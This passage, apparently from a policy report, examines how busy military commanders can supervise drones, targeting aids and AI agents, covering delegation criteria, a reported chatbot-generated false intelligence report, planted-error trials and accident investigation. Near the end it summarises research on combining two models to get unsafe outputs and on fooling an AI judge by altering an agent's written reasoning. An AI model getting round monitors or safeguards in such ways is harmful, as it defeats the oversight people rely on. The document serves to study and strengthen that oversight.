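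If neither condition holds, the commander should wait or drop the action. People who argue for delegation sometimes overlook this option. They conclude that the machine should decide because the commander has no time to check, even when the decision could wait.

These formulas suggest five criteria for delegation, starting with the time available compared with the time a proper check takes. If the commander has 20 seconds and a check takes 45, requiring approval adds delay and catches few errors. The second is reversibility, because a commander can correct a bad route but can't undo a missile strike. The third is the harm each kind of error would do, since failing to act can also kill people.

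The fourth criterion is reliability in current conditions, which can be much lower than average reliability. Software that is right 99% of the time normally and 60% of the time under jamming is right 95% of the time overall if one decision in ten occurs under jamming, so the commander needs to know which condition applies now. Fifth, someone must be able to notice an error, because people can't reverse a mistake they don't know about.

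### Routes, sensors, missiles and targets

The criteria lead to different arrangements for different decisions.

| Decision | Time to decide | Reversible? | Can people notice an error in time? | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route change | Often a minute or more | Usually, until the aircraft reaches danger | Yes, if the display shows the threats | Software acts within safe airspace and asks before leaving it |
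| Sensor tasking | Seconds to minutes | Yes, unless the event is over | Rarely | Software acts, but the commander reserves some sensor time |
| Missile defence | Seconds | No | Seldom | Software fires within narrow limits that the commander sets beforehand |
| Attack on a fixed site | Hours or days | No | Only if someone examines independent evidence | A person approves after a full check |

Suppose software makes a serious error in one of every 200 route changes, and one in ten of those errors destroys a $20 million drone. The expected loss is $10,000 per route change. A one-minute check that catches 80% of errors saves $8,000 on average, which is worth the commander's time in a quiet period but not while a missile is approaching. Restricting the software to airspace without known threats can avoid this choice, because most of its mistakes will then only waste fuel and the commander can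 leave it alone for much longer.

Sensor tasking, the choice of where to point cameras and radars, is riskier to delegate than it seems. The commander can redirect a camera in seconds, but only if someone realizes it is missing something. If software sends every drone to look at suspected missile launchers, the commander may never see that a nearby barracks has become a school. Reserving one look in ten for places the software has not selected would be slightly less efficient, but it would give the commander a chance to discover such omissions.

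The case for delegation is strongest in missile defence. If a missile is 40 seconds away and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it, the commander has 25 seconds to decide, which may be too few for a proper check. But this argument covers only objects that leave so little time. The limits on delegation should specify a speed, height and course that few friendly aircraft would match. They should also account for where friendly aircraft are, because the Patriot interceptor fired at a false missile track in 2003 hit an F-18.

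The limits also need a rule for equipment failure. Stopping automatic fire whenever the identification system fails makes friendly aircraft safer but leaves the ship more exposed. A superior should decide that trade-off before the mission. The crew must also be told about the failure, which did not happen with Gettysburg's watch team.

A fixed building usually leaves time for a full check. Suppose one record in 100 is wrong about who uses a building, and each resulting strike kills 50 people. In 1,000 strikes, ten would hit the wrong people and kill 500. Checking each target for two hours would take 2,000 hours and, if it caught 80% of the errors, save 400 lives, or one life for every five hours of work. A mobile launcher that is about to fire leaves much less time, more like missile defence, so a single rule for all "target approval" would be too slow for some targets and too lax for others.

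### When a decision aid makes more work

Decision aids seem to offer a compromise, because the software does the analysis and a person still decides. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and choose a friendly unit to attack it. One version of the aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances. The others ranked all the pairings, showed the top three, or recommended one. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

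When the aid was right, it made decisions more accurate, and a single recommendation helped most. When it was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three kinds of recommendation, even the full ranking that left every option on the screen, but not with the list of facts. The fall was larger with the more reliable aid, whose users had less reason to expect errors. Participants who received only facts still had to weigh the options themselves, which seems to have protected them.

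Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo therefore recommend extensive automation for gathering and analysing information but only moderate automation for choosing lethal actions. Their advice fits the trade-off between routine performance and recovery found in other research. It is harder to apply under heavy load, because a system that only lists facts leaves the most work to the commander. A commander with 15 seconds to answer may need a recommendation to do so in time.

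A fast aid can also create more work than it saves. If software proposes 30 targets an hour and each takes ten minutes to check, the headquarters needs five people to keep up. If it has only one, 24 of the 30 will wait or go through without a proper check.

Cyber defence teams are already overloaded with alerts. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. The teams said 83% of the alerts were false alarms. On the submarine in the 2026 proposal, one sailor would watch a network of nearly 1,000 devices and also review an AI's step-by-step explanations of its alerts. Such explanations take time to read, and earlier research found that they often misrepresent how the AI reached its answer.

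### The Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded

A decision aid can also hide the need to check information. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, revealed that a false intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The details come from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not commented.

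An analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst missed the mistake. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

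Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. According to BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*, military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence. They found that the chatbot's report, which one source said "almost started a war", had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

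The analyst had in effect delegated the conclusion to a chatbot, and the commanders apparently didn't know. No one had set limits on what the chatbot could decide, because it officially had no decision-making role. The report looked like any other, so rereading it would probably not have exposed the error. The officials found the error by checking the original intelligence.

A cargo ship is slow, so there was probably time to do this before the aircraft took off. A boarding could also have led to shooting between two nuclear powers. By the criteria above, this decision was a poor one to base on a machine conclusion that no one had checked.

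The incident also shows that human review can work, though luck may have played a part. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target identification and selection. One safeguard would be to mark each conclusion that came from AI and link it to the original intelligence. The analyst would spend a few more minutes on the report, but a busy commander could see at once what still needed checking.

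### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" possible. The people who authorise or operate the weapons must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive does not specify how much checking is enough, and it sets no minimum time for a decision or maximum workload for the person making it.

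Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither the 2012 directive nor its replacement makes clear what level of human judgement is appropriate or who determines it. One reason to keep the wording general is that a ship's gun and a list of buildings need different amounts of judgement. But a general rule could still require that commanders have enough time for the judgement each weapon needs. The present wording allows a weapon with every necessary control to be given to an operator who is too busy to use them.

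Congress may act before the Pentagon publishes the update that the White House ordered. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This could be stronger than the directive's design rule because it covers what people do as well as what the weapon allows. However, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill does not specify what that judgement would involve.

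### Is a hurried approval still human control?

An army facing a larger enemy has a strong case for delegation, because having a person check every decision takes time, and people may die as a result of the delay. Danylo Tsvok, a senior Ukrainian AI official, told the Associated Press that Ukraine must be "faster than the enemy in decision-making" (Gatopoulos and Arhirova, *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*). He said AI is already helping Ukraine hold territory while reducing the risks to its soldiers.

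US military planners also envisage AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and they warn that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". Both points appear in the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That account of current practice is compatible with the doctrine, which describes future warfare.

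But an army can speed up without handing over the final decision. In late 2024, CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* found that military AI there overwhelmingly supported people. If software cuts the time to find and identify a target from an hour to five minutes, the army can add a two-minute check and still be more than eight times as fast as before. The doctrine also relies on human monitoring, which is among the first tasks that busy people drop.

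The case for delegation is also strongest for missile defence and does not transfer easily to other settings. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy, but warns against assuming that experience with air defence applies to cities and ground combat. Developers train modern AI instead of programming each response, so its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is hard to predict. Nobody knows the formula's *p* for those conditions well enough to show that letting a system act unchecked does more good than harm.

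Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026) said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance told the hearing that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and warned about human control that amounts to an "approval button".

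The critics are right that requiring an officer's approval does not by itself give the officer control over a decision. If an officer approves every proposal without the time or information to reject a bad one, the results would be the same without the officer. Keeping the officer might make things worse, because other people would assume that someone had checked the proposals. The officer could also take the blame for a decision that the software effectively made.

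However, a short decision can still be a real one. Reading the altitude of Flight 655 would have taken about five seconds. Someone who has studied the area for days may need only a moment to see that a proposed target is a hospital. The length of time matters less than whether it is enough for the particular check, which reviewers can test by inserting wrong proposals and counting how many the officer rejects. The critics' argument also doesn't settle what a ship should do when a missile leaves no time for any check. Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective human supervision with timely intervention, but a person may be unable to intervene in time against a fast missile.

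People who would redesign oversight try to address both sides' concerns. Devitt would move careful judgement to before the mission, and Conklin and colleagues would save the operator's attention for the riskiest cases. Redesigning oversight is the most promising approach for a saturated commander because it treats attention as limited and doesn't assume that another approval step will always help.

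It could also make the loss of control harder to see. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that handling more alerts automatically under load could train operators to approve whatever remains. They would therefore record every case the software handled alone and regularly make operators review a sample. The review could catch dangerous cases that the software wrongly rated as routine. If one in 100 of the cases the software handled alone is dangerous and the operator reviews 50 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one dangerous case is 39%. But reviewing 50 cases takes time, so this safeguard needs quiet periods or more staff.

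Redesign also depends on people who understand the software's limits. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says service members must recognise when delegating a decision may be inappropriate (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). Daniels thinks staff shortages in the Pentagon's responsible-AI office could make it harder to teach them this. In February 2026, that office had filled three of its ten authorised positions.

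## How should a review before deployment test whether the commander can supervise?

The most direct test is to make the software err on purpose while the commander is busy, and count how often the commander corrects it in time. Existing reviews require many of the preparations for this, such as task analysis and realistic trials, but none of the main military rules sets a minimum share of a machine's errors that its supervisor must catch.

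### What existing reviews require

Under a 2022 Pentagon instruction on human-systems integration, programmes must plan staffing, training and human factors together with the equipment. Contractors who work to MIL-STD-46855A, a more detailed 2011 military standard on human engineering, analyse critical tasks, estimate the workload of each operator and of the crew, and compare the estimates with performance criteria. However, the standard binds a contractor only if the contract includes it, and a drone manufacturer may have little idea how often headquarters will call.

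The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons sets out a senior review in two stages, one before development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The directive requires the weapon's display to make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. It also requires training in the system's limits "in realistic operational conditions", as the Congressional Research Service notes. A weapon could meet all these requirements even if its operator is too busy to look at the display.

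Many systems also don't go through the senior review, including the ship defences that the directive exempts. If the four aircraft in the ten-minute example are unarmed, the directive doesn't apply to them, even though someone else may use their reports to decide where to drop a bomb.

Lawyers separately check whether the weapon is legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The article does not mention workload, but workload can affect whether a weapon is lawful. If it is lawful only when an operator checks each target for civilians, the lawyers need evidence that the operator will have time for those checks. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own rules.

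The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI, also covers software that is not part of a weapon. It makes senior officers accountable for AI and deals with how people and AI work together, but it leaves each project team to decide how much supervision is enough.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It also ordered officials to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. The definition is good, provided the tests also assess the person doing the monitoring, because a system might pass a test of the software alone just by having a working stop button.

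### The nuclear regulator's sequence

Nuclear power offers a more complete model. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use a guide, NUREG-0711, to review the human factors of a plant design. Its 2012 revision has 12 elements. Designers divide functions between people and automation, analyse the resulting tasks, work out how many operators the plant needs and with what qualifications, and identify the human actions that matter most for safety. After designing the displays, procedures and training, they validate the whole system by having trained crews run it in a realistic simulator.

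The validation covers equipment failures, shift changes, and both minimum and normal staffing. The designers must set acceptance criteria, and the people running the validation need some independence from those who designed the plant. Workload is one of several measures.

The main advantage of these steps over the military rules is that they depend on each other. The task analysis produces a staffing level, and the simulator trial can show that it is too low. A military programme can complete a workload analysis, a weapons test and a legal review without testing the finished system with a commander under a full workload.

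A power plant's equipment and procedures stay much the same for years, no enemy is trying to deceive its operators, and the plant can usually be shut down if they are confused. A mission commander may have none of these advantages, which is a reason to test more scenarios.

### A review in eight steps

The steps below combine existing standards with the evidence on how busy people supervise automation.

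| Step | What existing standards provide | What the evidence suggests adding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision the commander must be able to correct | NUREG-0711 identifies important human actions | A deadline for each correction |
| 2. Choose ordinary and worst-case scenarios | NUREG-0711 and the US directive require realistic conditions | A software error in the middle of a burst of other work |
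| 3. Analyse the whole job | MIL-STD-46855A and NUREG-0711 require task analysis | Calls from superiors |
| 4. Model the load | MIL-STD-46855A requires workload analysis | Monitoring as regular checks, and time spent waiting |
| 5. Run human-in-the-loop trials | NUREG-0711 requires them | Planted errors that trigger no alarm |
| 6. Set pass criteria | NUREG-0711 requires them | Errors caught in time as the main measure |
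| 7. Fix limits on staffing and delegation | NUREG-0711 covers staffing | Delegation limits based on the trial |
| 8. Name events that require a new review | The US directive covers changes to the weapon and its use | Changes to the commander's job |

### From the decision to the load

A reviewer needs a more specific claim to test than "the commander can supervise four drones", such as "the commander will notice that a drone is heading for an enemy radar and turn it back in time". If the drone will come within the radar's range in six minutes and needs one minute to turn away, the commander has five minutes to notice the problem and give the order.

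The reviewer should first test whether an experienced officer with the same screens and nothing else to do can find the error. If that officer can't find it, the problem is the data or the display, and reducing the commander's workload won't help. The Minab target record and Gettysburg's broken identification equipment might both have failed this check. The check takes little effort and keeps reviewers from blaming workload for errors that nobody could have seen.

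The scenarios should include a long quiet shift, when attention may drift, as well as the busiest few minutes. Roth and colleagues also recommend testing aids together, because several tools in one cockpit may give conflicting information. A route planner and a threat display might each work well alone but use threat reports of different ages, leaving the pilot to work out which is right.

The review should base its simulated calls from headquarters on logs of real operations or exercises. Planners may assume one routine report an hour, while a real superior calls three times in ten minutes when something goes wrong.

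In the ten-minute example, checking each of the four aircraft every five minutes brought the commander's utilisation to 120% once headquarters started calling. The reviewer can compare alternatives before anyone builds a simulator. The figures below assume that fewer aircraft mean proportionally fewer route proposals but no fewer calls. They also assume that a second officer who takes over all the calls needs two 30-second conversations with the commander.

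| Arrangement | Busy time in 600 s | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Four aircraft, commander alone | 720 s | 120% |
| Two aircraft, commander alone | 480 s | 80% |
| Four aircraft, second officer takes calls | 540 s | 90% |
| Three aircraft, second officer takes calls | 420 s | 70% |
| Four aircraft, second officer takes calls, software changes routes within safe airspace | 420 s | 70% |

The model rules out one commander with four aircraft and no help. It cannot establish that either 70% arrangement is safe, because it does not show whether the commander's checks would reveal an error. The risks also differ, because the commander still reviews every route in the three-aircraft arrangement, while nobody reviews the routine routes in the four-aircraft one. The status checks therefore matter more with four aircraft.

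### Planting errors

In the trial, commanders fly realistic missions in a simulator, and the reviewer secretly alters some of what the software proposes or displays. The software might suggest a route past a radar that moved an hour ago, label a friendly vehicle as hostile, or keep showing an old position for one drone. Each error should be one the software could plausibly make, and the commander must have some information that contradicts it. No alarm should sound, because errors the software doesn't detect most need a human check.

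The review should present each error to half the commanders in a quiet period and to the other half in a busy one, such as when headquarters calls. Otherwise, one condition could look safe only because its errors were easier to catch. Comparing the two conditions then shows how much the extra load affects supervision.

The trial also needs plenty of correct proposals, because a commander who rejects everything will catch every planted error but make no progress on the mission. The reviewer should count the good proposals the commander rejects and the other important tasks the commander drops. Commanders who know they are being assessed might focus on the drones and ignore the radio, so the simulated superior should call again, as a real one would.

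Errors should be rare enough that participants don't start looking for the next one. An hour-long session might contain one, and some sessions should contain none. Reviewers should analyze the first error each commander encounters separately, because the commander has not yet learned from the trial to expect one.

The participants should have the training and experience that ordinary commanders will have, unlike the two DARPA swarm commanders, who had helped develop their system. Puscas (2022) argues in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, that an interface is an effective means of control only if it is easy to use and its operators are adequately trained. A trial with developers as the operators does not properly test either condition.

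The main measure should be whether the commander catches errors in time, because this shows directly whether supervision works, whereas a comfortable workload may only mean that the commander has stopped checking. Workload scores still help explain the results. If a commander misses an error while talking to headquarters, the remedy may be to redirect the calls. If the commander misses it with time to spare, the display is more likely to be the cause. Commanders who caught every error but had a very high workload probably had little margin, so the reviewer could repeat the trial at the end of a long shift.

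For similar reasons, Roth and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of measure, including outcomes, how people reached them, participants' own assessments and physiological signals.

### How many caught errors are enough?

Commanders who catch all 20 planted errors in a test may still miss errors fairly often. If the true chance of missing an error is *m* and each error is independent, the chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With *m* at 14% and *n* at 20, this is about 5%. A perfect score on 20 errors therefore cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, that commanders miss almost one error in seven.

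When nobody misses an error, the upper bound on the miss rate is:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A handy approximation is 3 ÷ *n*. Misses raise the bound considerably.

| Planted errors | Missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 21.6% |
| 29 | 0 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

Requiring a perfect score also fails many good commanders. A commander who misses only 2% of errors has a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row. Allowing one miss in 93 errors raises the chance of passing to 44%, with the same protection against passing a poor commander. Larger trials can allow more misses, but each error takes simulator time.

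A commander who tends to skip checks will probably miss several errors, so one commander's results are not independent of each other. Statisticians often allow for this by dividing the number of errors by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number each person faces and *r* is the correlation between one person's results. Suppose 12 commanders face four errors each and *r* is 0.2. Their 48 errors count as only 30, and a perfect score gives an upper bound on the miss rate of about 9.5% instead of 6%. Testing more commanders is therefore better than giving a few commanders more errors. If a single commander catches all 20, the result is very weak evidence about anyone else.

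### Setting the pass mark

An acceptable miss rate depends on how often the software is wrong and how much harm its errors do. Suppose it makes 60 serious errors in 1,000 hours of flying. If commanders miss 10% of them, six get through. To keep the expected number to one, commanders can miss no more than one in 60, and showing this with 95% confidence would require them to catch all of 179 independent errors in a test. It may then be easier to improve the software or keep the drones away from danger than to prove that people can catch nearly every error.

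The reviewer should set the pass mark before the trial, so that nobody can choose one to fit the results, and should set a separate mark for the busiest scenario. If the 12 commanders catch all 24 errors in quiet periods and 18 of 24 when headquarters calls, they catch 88% overall, which may look respectable, but they miss a quarter of the errors during the calls.

For the four-aircraft arrangement with a second officer, the trial should include a general who insists on speaking to the commander. If error detection collapses whenever this happens, the air force can forbid such calls except to stop the mission, require the commander to put the drones in a safe holding pattern first, or allow fewer drones.

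### From results to limits

The approval should describe the arrangement that passed. It might allow one commander to supervise four unarmed drones while a second officer takes all calls and the software changes routes only within safe airspace. It should also state what happens if the second officer becomes unavailable. Sending two drones home would bring the commander's busy time back to 420 seconds, even if the commander took all the calls, provided the software kept handling routine routes. That fallback needs its own trial, because the commander would have to take over the calls while sending drones home.

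Puscas describes three widely discussed ways to control autonomous weapons: limiting the weapon itself, limiting where it operates, and letting people supervise and intervene during use. Tight limits on the weapon and where it operates leave the commander fewer dangerous errors to catch. Supervision then matters most when events make the plan's assumptions wrong. A trial should therefore include at least one case in which the software stays within its limits but those limits no longer fit the situation, as in the example of the refugees in the valley.

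### When to review again

The US directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. It also requires officials to monitor whether changes in the design or the operational environment call for more testing. These triggers are sensible, but they mostly concern the weapon, and supervision can get worse even when the weapon stays the same.

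A new review should also follow if the commander gets more machines, loses an assistant or takes on another duty. The same applies if headquarters demands more frequent reports, new commanders receive less training, or the equipment commanders use for checking becomes unreliable. In some cases, repeating the busiest scenario would be enough.

Approval records can provide another trigger. If software makes a serious error in one of every 200 proposals, a commander who catches them all should reject about five in 1,000, and the chance of rejecting none would be less than 1%. If a commander has rejected nothing, either the software has improved or the commander has stopped checking. Planting a few errors in the proposals would show which explanation is right.

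All this requires someone to keep watching after deployment, which the Pentagon does not always plan for. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them once they were in use. Officials on six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Some projects were at an early stage, so their plans may improve.

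### Software that adapts or acts in many steps

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of steps, choosing its own sources and tools and sometimes handing work to other agents. In June 2026, the Pentagon announced a network of such agents for battle management and targeting. Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

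Ordinary test methods may not be able to show that a commander can supervise an automated system. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and concluded that AI agents weaken all of them. One of these assumptions is that a human operator can act as an effective control. They did not assess methods for testing it, because that would require experiments with people, and they call this omission the largest gap.

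A planted-error trial could fill part of the gap, but it would need some changes. The reviewer should plant errors early in the chain as well as in the final recommendation. If the steps are independent, an agent that gets each one right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps without an error. But each step usually builds on the one before, so a single early mistake can shape an entire plan, and the commander may see only the polished result.

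Richard and colleagues describe an imaginary planner that gives supply, strike and intelligence-gathering problems to three separate agents. Each returns a reasonable plan, but the plans are based on different timetables and fail when combined. In another of their scenarios, an hour before the main attack begins, software reassigns the unit that is screening it. On screen this looks like any other reassignment, so it would be a good error to plant when testing whether the commander can supervise.

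Agents can also behave differently each time, even from the same starting point, so one commander might face a glaring error and the next a subtle one. Richard and colleagues discuss recording everything an agent receives and produces so that testers can replay a run. This would show every commander the same error. But a recording can't respond when the commander intervenes, so the live software would have to take over at that point.

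Test results can also go out of date without a software update. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a picture of nearby ships from one watch to the next. It stores its own guesses alongside real observations, and the relieving officer cannot tell them apart. The version number is unchanged, so the usual rules do not require a new test. As one remedy, they discuss keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, feeding it a sample of the live system's inputs, and comparing the outputs of the two. A growing difference would be a reason to test the commander again, since what the commander learned about the software's mistakes may no longer apply.

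Testing each agent separately isn't enough either, because agents can fail in combination in ways they don't fail alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two AI models each complied with less than 3% of malicious requests, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe results 43% of the time. The experiment tested a deliberate attack on a system with no commander, so its figures don't apply to military planning.

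Reviewers might want another AI to read the long logs and judge whether the agent made a mistake, but that judge needs testing too. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Reviewers can avoid much of this problem with planted errors, because they already know the right answer.

These conclusions come from comparing test methods with the properties of agents, and nobody has yet confirmed them in military operations. The comparison also had to rely on public documents, so classified programmes may already have better methods. The argument for narrow claims is still persuasive, because a reviewer may be able to show that commanders catch most errors in one kind of mission with one configuration of an agent, but has little basis for approving an adaptable agent for command work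 in general.

### Who should run the trial?

The reviewer should not report to the person responsible for fielding the system on time, because that person has a reason to prefer tests in which the errors are easy to catch and little else is happening.

US plans for autonomous systems may place testing close to development and deployment. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one Pentagon office is expected to handle both technology development and developmental testing. A joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would also give a proposed robotics command its own authority over operational tests. Trials are more realistic when testers work closely with users, but a task force that must deploy a system should not make the final decision on whether it passed.

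The Pentagon has a separate director of operational test and evaluation, who approves test plans for major programmes and any others placed under the office's oversight. A small drone project may fall outside that oversight, in which case another unit or service could run the trial.

To be independent, the reviewer must control the parts of the trial that determine the result. The reviewer should choose the scenarios and planted errors, keep them secret from the participants, hold the original logs, and report directly to the official who approves deployment. The developers still have to help, because outsiders may not know how the software tends to fail. They could supply a list of known weaknesses. The reviewer would then pick some errors from that list and add others that the developers have not seen. Officers from the real headquarters should play the superiors, since they know best what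 they would ask.

Qualified reviewers may be hard to find. KJZZ reports that the Government Accountability Office found the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the vacancies in its responsible-AI office.

### Cost, delay and realism

A trial with 12 commanders and 48 errors is affordable for an expensive system. If each error has its own one-hour session, plus an hour of preparation, the trial needs 96 simulator hours. Adding an equal number of sessions without errors would double this to 192 hours, or 24 eight-hour days. For comparison, the Reaper that crashed in 2023 cost $26.1 million. For a cheap unarmed drone, a load model and a few sessions may be enough, as long as nobody claims they show that the commander's miss rate is low.

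Delay is a more serious objection. A base under drone attack may lose people while its new defences await approval. In a memo signed in September 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh this risk alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The memo calls for legal reviews of such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

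Test results for commanders transfer between services less easily than results for hardware. If one service has shown that an interceptor doesn't explode in storage, another has little reason to check again. But the person operating the system may have no other duties in one service and be a busy watch officer in another. Whether the second service tests its commanders again therefore depends largely on whether officials treat a change in the operator's job as a material change.

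The memo also allows interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, which could save time without skipping the trial. An air force could let commanders supervise two drones now, run the trial with four, and raise the limit if they pass. But an interim approval should expire automatically, because otherwise the trial may never happen.

In a letter to Hegseth about the White House's order to update the autonomous weapons directive, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement, which would increase the risk of friendly fire. Hasty fielding can also cause delays later, because commanders may restrict a weapon's use if it shoots down a friendly aircraft, as they did with Patriot in 2003.

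The objection that simulators are unrealistic is partly right. Nobody in a simulator fears death, participants know that someone is watching, and reviewers plant the errors they expect, while real software may fail in ways they don't expect. Most of these differences probably make the commander look better than in combat, though a simulator can also leave out helpful cues, such as a worried voice on the radio.

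A failed trial is therefore more informative than a successful one. Commanders who miss a quarter of the errors when they are rested and know they are being assessed are unlikely to do better when they are tired and under fire, but those who catch every error in the trial could still perform much worse in combat.

Reviewers can narrow the gap by continuing to plant errors after deployment. Airport security systems similarly project images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A military version would be safe only if a false proposal could never take effect, so the software would have to withdraw it as soon as the commander approved it. Even then, the proposal would take some of the commander's attention, so this testing belongs in training flights and exercises, not in a live air battle.

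## How should an investigation after a failure examine the commander's load?

Unlike reviewers who plant an error in a trial, investigators of a real failure learn what the commander ought to have noticed only from the result, which makes the missed cue look obvious. This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each possible outcome had been. People who knew the outcome rated it as more likely than people who did not, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

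Telling investigators to ignore the outcome is not enough, because they can also spend a week studying one drone's track, while the commander had a few seconds for it among many other tracks, calls and proposals. To judge the commander fairly, investigators have to reconstruct those other tasks and take them into account.

### Rebuilding the commander's view

Suppose the commander in the ten-minute example loses a drone to enemy air defences. The drone turned the wrong way at 4:00, and an order given by 7:00 would have saved it. The logs contain more detail about what happened than a summary, which might record only that the error was on the screen for three minutes.

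| Time | Commander's task | Tasks waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00–4:45 | Checking another drone | A route proposal from 4:10; a radio call from 4:20 |
| 4:45–5:00 | Answering the radio | The route proposal |
| 5:00–6:00 | Reviewing the route | A call from headquarters from 5:40 |
| 6:00–6:50 | Answering headquarters | A check of the drone that turned |
| 6:50–7:35 | Checking the drone that turned | None |

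The commander had ten seconds left for a check that takes 45. If headquarters had waited to call, the commander would have finished the check at 6:45 and could have saved the drone. Investigators can ask why the superior called, whether the commander could have delayed the call, and why the software raised no alarm.

A full reconstruction would also include what each display showed, which windows covered others, and every message, interruption and order, including standing orders such as a rule to answer headquarters at once. Even then, investigators can tell from a log only that information was on the screen, not whether the commander saw it.

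Investigators should also look for the same cue on missions that ended well. If drones made 40 similar turns that month and 39 were harmless, the turn was a weak warning at the time, even if it seems obvious afterwards.

### Sorting causes by level

A timeline does not explain why the commander had so much to do. To trace causes further back, the US military uses the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which builds on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. In that model, an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. Analysts work up through four levels of causes, starting with the acts closest to the accident.

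*The Role of Human Causal Factors in U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents* (Manning, Rash and colleagues, 2004) applied the system to all 56 drone accidents in the US Army's database from 1995 to early 2003 and found human error in 18.

| Level | Examples that could involve load | Accidents, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Omitting a checklist item; misdiagnosing an emergency | 11 (61%) |
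| Preconditions | Fatigue; complacency; poor crew coordination | 1 (6%) |
| Unsafe supervision | Providing too few people or too little chance to rest | 9 (50%) |
| Organisational influences | Time pressure; lack of money or staff | 8 (44%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because many accidents had causes at several levels. The 18 accidents make up 32% of the total, or 46% if the 17 accidents with no established cause are excluded.

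The only precondition found was poor coordination between a student and an instructor. The Army often failed to record fatigue and overload, so this finding doesn't show that they hardly mattered. Only 35 of the 56 reports had a usable figure for the operator's hours on duty, and only 33 had one for sleep. Eleven reports listed zero for both. The form's question about human error was whether the individual had made a mistake, yes or no.

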